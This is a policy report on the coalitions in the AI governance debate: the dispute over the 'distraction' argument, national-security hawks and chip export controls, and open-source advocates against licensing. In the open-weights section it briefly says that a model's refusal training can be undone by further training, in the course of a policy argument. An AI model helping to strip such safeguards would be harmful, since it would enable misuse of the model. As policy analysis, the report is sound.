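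Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of powerful digital minds is itself harmful, because it makes people trust a chatbot's answers too readily and shifts responsibility from the company that built the system to the system. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products produced. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants under automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had used, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. They did not want either academics or technology executives to decide on everyone's behalf.

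Margaret Mitchell, who worked on both the paper and the reply, also told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Reuters identifies the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute.

In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to the species. He argued that critics who dismiss extinction must therefore be extremely sure they are right, and he doubted that *Nature*'s editors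 had the expertise to be that sure.

The usual objection to this principle is that even a very improbable story could block any project if it were horrifying enough. Price answered that the probabilities experts had given for an AI disaster were far from tiny, but that will not persuade someone who thinks those experts are guessing. His principle also supports giving extinction some attention but doesn't determine how much, and he accepted that time and money are limited. He wanted the same institutions to work on both kinds of risk.

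Ethics groups made a concerted push in August 2023, while the White House was preparing its executive order. *Advocates Call for White House Action on AI Harms* (Miller, 2023) describes three sets of demands sent to the administration or made public within one week. The Algorithmic Justice League, the Data & Society Research Institute and others asked for anti-discrimination testing in the order and for a dedicated office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The Center for American Progress asked the White House to codify the Blueprint and to issue the order by the end of the year. AI Now, Accountable Tech and the privacy group EPIC published a framework called Zero Trust AI Governance, in which they demanded that existing law be enforced, that there be clear prohibitions, and that large companies have to prove their systems were not harmful.

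Two of these demands, for a test and an office, were practical enough that the people drafting the order could write them into it. The October order included civil-rights provisions, so talk of extinction had not pushed civil rights off the White House's agenda.

### The distraction hypothesis as an argument

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from harms AI does now. For it to matter to policy, four things have to be true:

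1. Officials, legislators, journalists and funders have limited time and money for AI.
2. In 2023 talk of extinction took up some of that time and money.
3. Otherwise, they would have spent at least part of it on present harms.
4. That extra effort would have given people protection that they did not get.

The first two are hard to dispute. Most of the argument is about the third, where it is easy to confuse a falling share with a falling amount. Suppose a senator's office spends 10 hours a month on AI, all of it on discrimination. After ChatGPT appears, the office spends 40 hours a month, half of it on extinction. Discrimination's share falls from 100 percent to 50 percent, but the time spent on it doubles to 20 hours. Whether talk of extinction took time away from discrimination depends on what the office would have done otherwise. If ChatGPT alone would have led the office to spend 40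 hours on discrimination, talk of extinction took away 20 of them. If the office took more interest in AI only because it feared extinction, discrimination gained 10 hours.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues drew on the media debate to reconstruct another version of the distraction argument. In this version, talk of extinction distracts from present harms through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

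On balance, Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the causal claims behind the argument that talk of extinction distracts from other AI harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than fear of extinction. Executives had long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

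One of them, Risto Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute. Their reasoning does not depend on his employer, but they show gaps in the critics' case more convincingly than they prove the opposite. For example, a governor who signs bills on deepfakes might have signed stronger ones if he had not also been dealing with catastrophic risk.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

The best direct evidence is about the public and comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one study.

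The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how probable these were within ten years (likelihood) and how much they would matter if they happened (impact).

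As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows their effects on that concern, compared with the control group.

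| Judgement about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. The researchers adjusted the P value because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and some would look significant by chance.

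Only one of the seven effects is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is too close to the conventional limit of 0.05 for the result to be ignored. But the effect did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. Study 3 estimated a change of +0.11 points, and its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely. The two samples did differ, since half the participants in Study 2 were British.

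Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps many participants did not take the question literally.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what the public thought after reading five headlines. They did not measure officials' time or the space for legislation, which matter more to the ethics groups' complaint. A Senate committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot use that morning for a hearing on hiring software, even if voters can worry about both. The experiments also began about a year after the pause letter, when even the control group had lived through months of news about extinction, so they tested the effect of adding a little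 more of it.

### Searches, grants and messages

Swoboda and colleagues also relied on figures about attention and funding from 2023. The person who collected them worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety advocates than to the ethics groups. The two analyses are therefore not independent, and both have a connection to the safety side. The figures are easy to check, though, and most of them count against the distraction hypothesis.

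Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and the AI Now Institute were higher after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 than in the months before it. A simple statistical model estimated that interest in extinction slightly reduced searches about copyright, slightly increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and had no clear effect on searches for most other topics. The estimates depend on the unrealistic assumption that general interest in AI was the only other thing affecting both kinds of search.

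Ethics groups also continued to receive grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier three-year grant of $1 million. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without saying when they would spend it. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction statement. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they cannot show what ethics groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

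A later test suggests that talk of extinction is a poor way to win the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes, and participants repeatedly saw four at a time and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

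Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public against AI's dangers, including catastrophic ones, and tested messages to find ones that would work. They measured how appealing each message was, not whether one crowds out another. The results were mixed for ethics groups, because messages about inequality also did badly. Public concern about AI's present effects does not automatically become support for civil-rights organisations' main causes.

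This evidence makes it unlikely that talk of extinction reduced public concern about present harms or cut off the money to address them. It is much weaker evidence about officials' attention. The clearest case of displacement is the Bletchley summit, where only one of four sessions on risk dealt with AI's wider effects on society, because the organisers had decided that other bodies should handle those. A proper test would compare officials' diaries, hearing schedules and successive drafts of bills before and after the spring of 2023, but none of these studies used such records. In the American documents from before 2021, economic growth was the stronger competitor for officials' attention.

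### Why so few alliances formed

The case for an alliance was that the same few companies build AI systems and decide when to release them, whether the danger comes from the systems' errors or from their abilities. A rule that makes those companies disclose more, test more and answer for the results would help with both kinds of harm. Price cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 that the two concerns belong together because present decisions about technology can constrain later ones.

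Even hostile documents showed the overlap in proposals that Bristow and colleagues found. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the pause letter that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI. AI Now wanted companies to prove that a model was fit for release, which is close to what a licence would require. The institute also used the same comparison with medicine that supporters of licensing liked.

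Agreement on remedies was not enough to unite the two sides, because each thought the other's description of the problem was harmful. Safety advocates wanted to warn people that AI might become too powerful to control. Gebru and her colleagues thought such warnings advertised the companies' products and excused the people who built those products. A joint statement would have been hard to write, because each side's main reason for signing would have put the other off.

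Many safety advocates also depended on the companies for access to models, whereas AI Now wanted to reduce the companies' power and regarded cooperating with them as a losing strategy. Safety advocates' ties to wealthy technology investors, and the charge that they held a dangerous ideology, made it harder for the two groups to work together.

The two sides also had little need of each other in 2023. Safety advocates could reach Rishi Sunak's advisers and the Senate offices where Horizon's fellows worked. Ethics groups had contacts in the White House science office, the FTC and the civil-rights agencies. When officials were asking for proposals, each side could deliver its own more quickly than it could negotiate a joint one with people who had just attacked it in public.

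Politicians sometimes combined the two agendas, as Blumenthal and Hawley did in their framework. Formal cooperation between the two sides grew later, once both opposed proposals to override state AI laws, and led to joint appeals such as the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders.

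## How did national-security hawks shape the debate?

National-security hawks needed the policy window of 2023 less than any other coalition. An official commission had been drafting bills since 2020, Congress had passed some of its proposals before ChatGPT's release, and the United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The hawks had also argued that America was competing with China over AI. Companies, safety advocates and opponents of regulation all used that argument in 2023, often for opposing purposes.

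### A commission that wrote its own bills

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president. Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also served. As Simonite (2021) pointed out in the *Wired* article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech*, their companies competed for Pentagon contracts.

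NSCAI published proposed legislative language before its final report, in an appendix to its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The 756-page *Final Report* followed in March 2021. According to its preface, the commission supplied draft bills and executive orders to help Congress and the president move rapidly. Congressional aides could copy the proposals they liked into bills.

By the commission's own count, 19 of its recommendations were in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which Congress approved in December 2020. A former spokesperson gave the same figure to The Batch, a newsletter, for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), while the commission's closing statement, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (2021), put it at "over 19". The figure counts recommendations within a single act, not separate laws. Some were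 modest, such as having the head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, or using an existing exchange programme to bring in staff from technology companies.

The commission closed in October 2021, so its count leaves out later acts. A House committee adopted 11 amendments to the next year's defence bill based on the commission's recommendations, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Lamberth (2021), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found "several" recommendations in the final act and regretted that there were not more, especially on recruiting talent and research infrastructure. The act also ordered the Pentagon to report whether it intended to carry out each recommendation, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary AI Provisions National Defense Authorization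 Act 2022*, so officials still had to consider proposals that Congress had not adopted.

The hawks also had a reliable way to get text into law through the defence act that Congress passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills. A licensing law for frontier models would have needed its own majority, whereas a paragraph on military AI could pass in the same bill as soldiers' pay. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has gone through this bill.

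Four days after the commission expired, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021) reported that a Schmidt family fund paid for it. Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, became its chief executive, and Work joined the board. They modelled it on a 1950s project, led by Henry Kissinger, that helped shape American strategy in the Cold War.

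This continuity helped when Chuck Schumer held his AI Insight Forums in autumn 2023. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, Bajraktari thanked Schumer and the three senators working with him for having led the Senate's efforts to act on the commission's strategy. He was presenting familiar proposals to people who had already supported them. One was to double spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. In May 2024 the four senators adopted the $32 billion target in the Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), although the roadmap could not itself appropriate the money.

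Critics thought the commission had served its members' companies. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Simonite that it was "extraordinarily conflicted". Ben Winters of the privacy group EPIC complained that it had recommended neither a comprehensive privacy law nor concrete rights for people harmed by AI. Bajraktari answered that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as foreign allies. Still, several commissioners had a conflict of interest, because they worked for companies that sold AI products and cloud services, and the commission had urged the Pentagon to use commercial AI products and a pool of approved cloud companies.

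### The case for a contest with China

*Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), given to two House subcommittees, sets out the hawks' reasoning most clearly. Schmidt and colleagues argued that AI is useful in almost every field, civilian or military, because a machine that perceives and acts faster than a person gives its owner an advantage. They warned that China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends continued, and that human operators would be unable to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile raids without AI of their own. They also said the government was neither organised nor spending enough to win. They therefore wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025, and the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

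The hawks acknowledged the dangers of AI. They wanted Washington to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They also proposed better testing of military systems and talks with rivals about how AI might destabilise a crisis. But they rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in America's interest. They thought properly tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander had authorised their use.

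The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that the United States had to deny and delay China's access to technology as well as innovate faster. A "run faster" approach would fail on its own, the committee said, because China subsidised its industries heavily and acquired foreign technology by theft and pressure. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* cites an estimate that Chinese technology theft costs the United States $300 billion to $600 billion a year. The range is wide and covers technology of every kind, so it is little help in estimating losses from AI in particular.

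The hawks' argument depends heavily on how close China was. Bajraktari himself told the senators in 2023 that almost all the leading generative models were American. That made the danger less immediate, but a country can lose a lead, and the hawks' proposals on education, chip factories and military purchasing would take years to have any effect. Other critics, whose views The Batch summarised, feared that promoting military AI would start an arms race like the nuclear one and make the world less stable. The hawks replied that the race had already begun. Neither side could easily prove its case, because a country that prepares for an arms race gives its rival a reason to do the same.

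### One argument for opposite policies

Nearly everyone in Washington agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China, but the policy this called for depended on what threatened the lead. If China might buy or steal what it could not make, the government should control chips and protect model weights. If a hostile group might use an American model to design a pathogen, the government should test models for dangerous capabilities. If the main threat was delay at home, Congress should avoid rules that slow American companies. Speakers could rely on the agreement about China without defending their claim about what threatened the lead.

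The AI Now Institute traced how technology companies had used competition with China to argue against regulation before 2023. A news photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that antitrust bills in the House endangered national security. Former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all 12 signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, cited the race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill. SCSP recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI that year, without specifying them.

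AI Now noted that the Chinese government was enforcing competition law against companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and had introduced extensive rules on personal data. President Biden's 2021 order on competition also rejected the idea that America needed domestic monopolies to compete with foreign ones. These points refute the picture of China as a country without rules for technology companies, but some American rule might still slow American developers, which has to be judged rule by rule. The commission was not simply an ally of the large companies either, since its final report had warned that concentration in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness, because start-ups could not afford the computing power and large firms were drawing talent away from everyone else.

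The Senate Judiciary subcommittee's 2023 hearings show that concern about competition with China could support different policies. At the May hearing, Sam Altman asked for a new agency but named the race with China as a risk of creating one. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes Senator Chris Coons, who worried at the same hearing that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and who wanted to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy. That concern could support strict rules or none. In September, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" and asked senators to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Nvidia made the chips that the export controls restricted, so it had a direct interest in how the senators weighed these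 concerns.

At a later hearing Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, contrasted China's state-driven approach to regulation with America's market-driven one and warned senators not to copy China's rules. The earlier argument had treated China as a competitor that might benefit from American caution, but Gupta used it as an example of too much regulation.

Leach calls this way of speaking "AI nationalism" and argues that senators adopted it from industry witnesses. She shows that both groups spoke this way, but her evidence does not establish who learned it from whom. Congress's own commission had been making the same case since 2019, so senators could have adopted it without hearing it from Altman or Dally. Industry may still have influenced them through the commission, whose members included technology executives.

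### Where hawks and safety advocates met

Some of the same people and organisations served both coalitions. Jason Matheny was an NSCAI commissioner and CSET's founding director before he ran RAND and recommended licences for frontier models. He recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House, and *Semafor*, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. CNAS staff praised the NSCAI's plan, and a CNAS researcher helped write "Frontier AI Regulation".

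Hawks and safety advocates both wanted controls on chips, whether or not they shared each other's reasons. Hawks believed that fewer chips for China meant a weaker Chinese military. Safety advocates saw computing power as the only ingredient of a frontier model that a government could count and trace, and thought that a government that knew where the chips were could also know who was training such models.

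There is little sign that the two sides bargained as allies would, each supporting something it did not want in return for help with something it did. SCSP did not back a pause or a general licence. Bajraktari told the senators that existing agencies should first deal with AI in their own sectors and that a central authority might fill the gaps later, a position closer to Google's than to Matheny's.

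Safety advocates and national-security hawks came to worry about AI misuse independently. In March 2021, long before ChatGPT, Schmidt and colleagues had warned that AI would speed up both biotechnology and cyberattacks, and had asked the government to make biosecurity a top priority. Safety advocates did find it useful to talk about national security, since a senator who found rogue AI far-fetched could still worry about terrorists using a chatbot.

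Shared beliefs explain most of the overlap between national-security hawks and AI safety advocates. Both groups expected AI to become extremely powerful, soon enough that governments should prepare, and both feared what an enemy could do with it. They disagreed about their own country's developers. The hawks thought the gravest danger was that America would move too slowly, while many safety advocates thought everyone was moving too fast. Whatever the motives behind it, the overlap gave safety advocates colleagues with security experience and a way to present their concerns to officials who had no interest in philosophy.

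### Chip controls before ChatGPT

The hawks' largest success came before the policy window of 2023. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Allen (2023), an analyst at CSIS, describes this as a reversal of nearly three decades of American policy. Earlier controls had generally depended on who the Chinese buyers were or how they would use the product. The new controls covered the whole country, so internet companies and weapons laboratories alike needed licences.

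The Commerce Department did not need a new law, because Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Hawks had complained that officials were not using it. The act required the department to identify emerging technologies that were essential to national security, and NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) criticized the department for not having identified any by March 2021. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* also found that, under older controls, the United States required licences for a range of chip technologies but approved most of the applications.

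The commission, CSET and CNAS had all studied where China depended on foreign suppliers. CNAS proposed deeper controls on chip-making machines and their components, in cooperation with allies. The commission's proposal was narrower than the rule that followed.

| Subject | What the commission proposed in March 2021 | What the United States did in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Agree with the Netherlands and Japan to refuse most licences for the most advanced machines | Restricted equipment for advanced Chinese factories without waiting for the two allies |
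| Advanced AI chips | Stop American companies from supplying mass surveillance, and have them report sales to China | Required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to anyone in China |
| AI algorithms | No controls, because the algorithms were too widely available | No controls |

The commission had warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips could badly damage the American chip industry, so it contributed mainly by making such controls respectable and identifying the equipment that China could not replace, more than by designing the rule. Part of this was not new. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reported that American regulators had long tried in practice to keep China's chip industry two generations behind, and that the commission wanted to make this official policy. Some tightening was probably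 coming anyway, but the analysts who had mapped the supply chain, and who held White House posts by 2022, made it possible to tighten quickly and precisely.

### Tightened, loosened and tightened again

Companies soon found ways round the first rule. It applied to chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with that speed reduced. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the test and closed other loopholes, while keeping the licence requirement for the whole of China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

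Biden's officials kept adding to the controls until they left office. In December 2024, they put 140 more companies on a trade blacklist and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data (Allen and Goldston, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, 2025). In January 2025, a week before President Trump took office, they issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and, for the first time, controlled the weights of the most capable closed models (those with unpublished weights) (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Of all the regulations, this rule came closest to combining the hawks' concern about China with the safety advocates' concern about frontier models.

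In May 2025, when most companies were due to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but now they would judge each application separately.

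Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls confirmed that the 2023 rule on Chinese companies abroad remained fully in force. The rule required a seller to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example. But it did not cover sales to a Malaysian company that rented the same chips to the Chinese company over the internet, because no chip went to a Chinese owner.

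Lawmakers wanted to close this gap. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The administration then used its existing powers instead, issuing a rule in November 2026. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that the rule followed an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, which had drawn attention to chip exports. In its announcement, the bureau credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

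The rule regulates the hardware rather than its rental. It now requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for American companies, because officials feared that buyers there would divert chips to China. The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the bureau filed it for public inspection.

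The great advantage of using existing legal powers is speed, because advocates have to convince only a few officials instead of both chambers of Congress. A finished analysis is most useful when those officials can act on it immediately. The disadvantage is that later officials can undo the work just as easily. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, and Nvidia needed only the president's agreement to regain part of its Chinese market. But the central idea of 2022, that companies need the government's permission to sell the best AI chips to China, has survived a change of the party in power and several shifts in how often the government is willing to grant it.

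A coalition cannot choose who will use a government power once officials are accustomed to it. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in early 2025 asking it to keep the chip controls. In June 2026, the same administration applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

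## How did open-source advocates organise against licensing?

In 2023 anyone with an internet connection could download an open-weight model, and open-source advocates wanted to keep it that way. Their coalition included volunteer research groups, software foundations, start-up investors and Meta. These groups had little in common except the fear that rules written with ChatGPT in mind would make it impossible to publish a model. They organised first in Europe, where a bill was already under negotiation, and they also had their hardest fight there.

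### Why licensing threatens open release

A licence usually carries conditions that continue after approval, such as the monitoring in Microsoft's blueprint or the incident reports in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. OpenAI could meet both conditions because its customers never held a copy of GPT-4.

Suppose a regulator discovers, six months after approving a model, that it is good at writing a certain kind of malware. A company that sells access can retrain the model or block such requests, and every customer gets the change at once. A company that published the weights can upload a corrected file, but people who have the old one can keep using it, and the malware writers will. The publisher does not know who they are, and every downloaded copy would still work even if the regulator withdrew the licence.

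Under a licensing law, the publisher of an open model would have to prove before release that the model would stay safe once strangers had it, which hardly any publisher could do. The law could therefore end the open release of the models it covered, even if it never mentioned open release.

No EU institution proposed an American-style licence, but the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 placed duties on the makers of "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper from EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and three other organisations, explains why volunteers could not meet these duties. The draft required a quality-management system, which presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law, and independent experts, who cost money. It also required records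 of energy use, which only the owner of the computers can measure, and documentation to be kept for ten years. EleutherAI has published more than two dozen language models, but for nearly three years it was a group of volunteers with no legal entity, so it is hard to say who would have kept the documentation or held a licence.

### The case for open weights and the safety reply

Outsiders can find faults in an open system that they could only suspect in a closed one. EleutherAI's paper cites Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into glamorous illustrations and produced sexualised images of women. The app relied on Stable Diffusion, an open image model trained on a public dataset, so a reporter could search the dataset and find pictures that encouraged such output. Closed image models show similar biases, but outsiders cannot trace them to their source.

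Researchers also need models they can inspect. EleutherAI's Pythia suite consists of 16 language models trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 versions of each saved during training. Researchers can use it to study how a model comes to repeat passages from its training text, or how bias in that text leads to bias in its answers. Companies that sell access to their models have little reason to release anything similar.

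The economic argument starts from the high cost of training a model, which a small firm can avoid by adapting somebody else's model to Spanish or to legal work for a tiny fraction of the amount. If the only good models are closed, the firm must send its data to, and depend on, a supplier that can raise its prices or enter the same market. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* adds that public bodies and companies can run an open model themselves and keep sensitive data on their own systems.

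Supporters of open models often compare them with Linux, a free operating system whose users find and repair flaws quickly because anyone can read the code. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) relies on this comparison. Safety advocates reasonably reply that someone who runs Linux wants the repair because the flaw endangers their own computer, whereas someone using a model to plan an attack does not want it and cannot be made to install it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, which favours European open-weight developers, also distinguishes open models from traditional open-source software because the models are harder to govern.

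Safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train a model further so that it refuses dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can train it again to comply, using the same cheap methods that let a small firm teach a model Spanish. Some models are released without safeguards in the first place. When Meta released Llama 2, it described safety tests of the versions it had tuned for conversation, but it also published the raw version from before that tuning.

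The strongest safety argument against open release is that it is irreversible. A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one, which is a reason for caution even if the danger is improbable. LAION warned of another irreversible loss, in which Europe could pass a "point-of-no-return" and become a permanent customer of a few foreign companies. But markets sometimes reopen, so that loss could be reversed, unlike the release of a model.

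How much this matters depends on what a model lets people do that they could not already do without it. In 2023 that consideration favoured openness, since even "Frontier AI Regulation", which made the case for safety rules, was chiefly concerned with the next generation of models. Some open-source advocates accepted part of the safety case. In *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), Zuzanna Warso of the European think tank Open Future accepted that developers must deal with some risks while building a foundation model, because nobody can fully deal with them later. People who agreed on that much could have settled for strict rules above a threshold and light ones below it, an approach the EU eventually adopted.

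### From an open letter to an industry alliance

LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets for training AI, sent a letter to the European Parliament on 28 April 2023. Its supporters included a European network of AI laboratories, a German association with more than 400 member companies and one of the developers of Stable Diffusion. They said they welcomed regulation, and asked the Parliament to set rules that open-source projects could reasonably follow, match duties to a model's actual risk, and fund public supercomputers where researchers could study large models.

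Investors joined in at the end of June, after the Parliament had adopted its draft. About 150 European companies signed an open letter complaining that developers of foundation models would face heavy costs and liability. The letter was started by the chairman of Airbus, a partner in the venture fund La Famiglia, and Cédric O, a former French minister who was advising the start-up Mistral AI. Marc Andreessen had published his attack on AI regulation earlier that month.

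Meta then gave the coalition a product to defend when it released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and most commercial uses. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, and argued that openness was safer because thousands of outsiders would test the models and find problems quickly. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) also pointed out a commercial motive: a free model could attract developers to Meta and give them an alternative to OpenAI. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it could afford to give a model away.

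Meta described Llama 2 as open source, but its licence restricted who could use the model and how. Under the *Llama 2 Community License* (2023), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) reported that this seemed to shut out a few social media rivals, such as Snapchat. Nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. The licence also banned a list of uses, though Meta had no way to monitor users, and disclaimed liability for the results. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, objected that an open-source licence may not discriminate between users. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it asked Meta to correct its description.

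Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organised the best-known American statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It appeared in the week of Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit, and more than 1,500 people signed it within about a week. The statement conceded that criminals could abuse open models and careless developers could misapply them, but held that the same was true of closed ones. It called the belief that tight corporate control was the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Mozilla then complained in *A Third Way on AI* that some of the talk at Bletchley had hinted at licensing, and quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought licences would concentrate the industry further and might make AI more dangerous.

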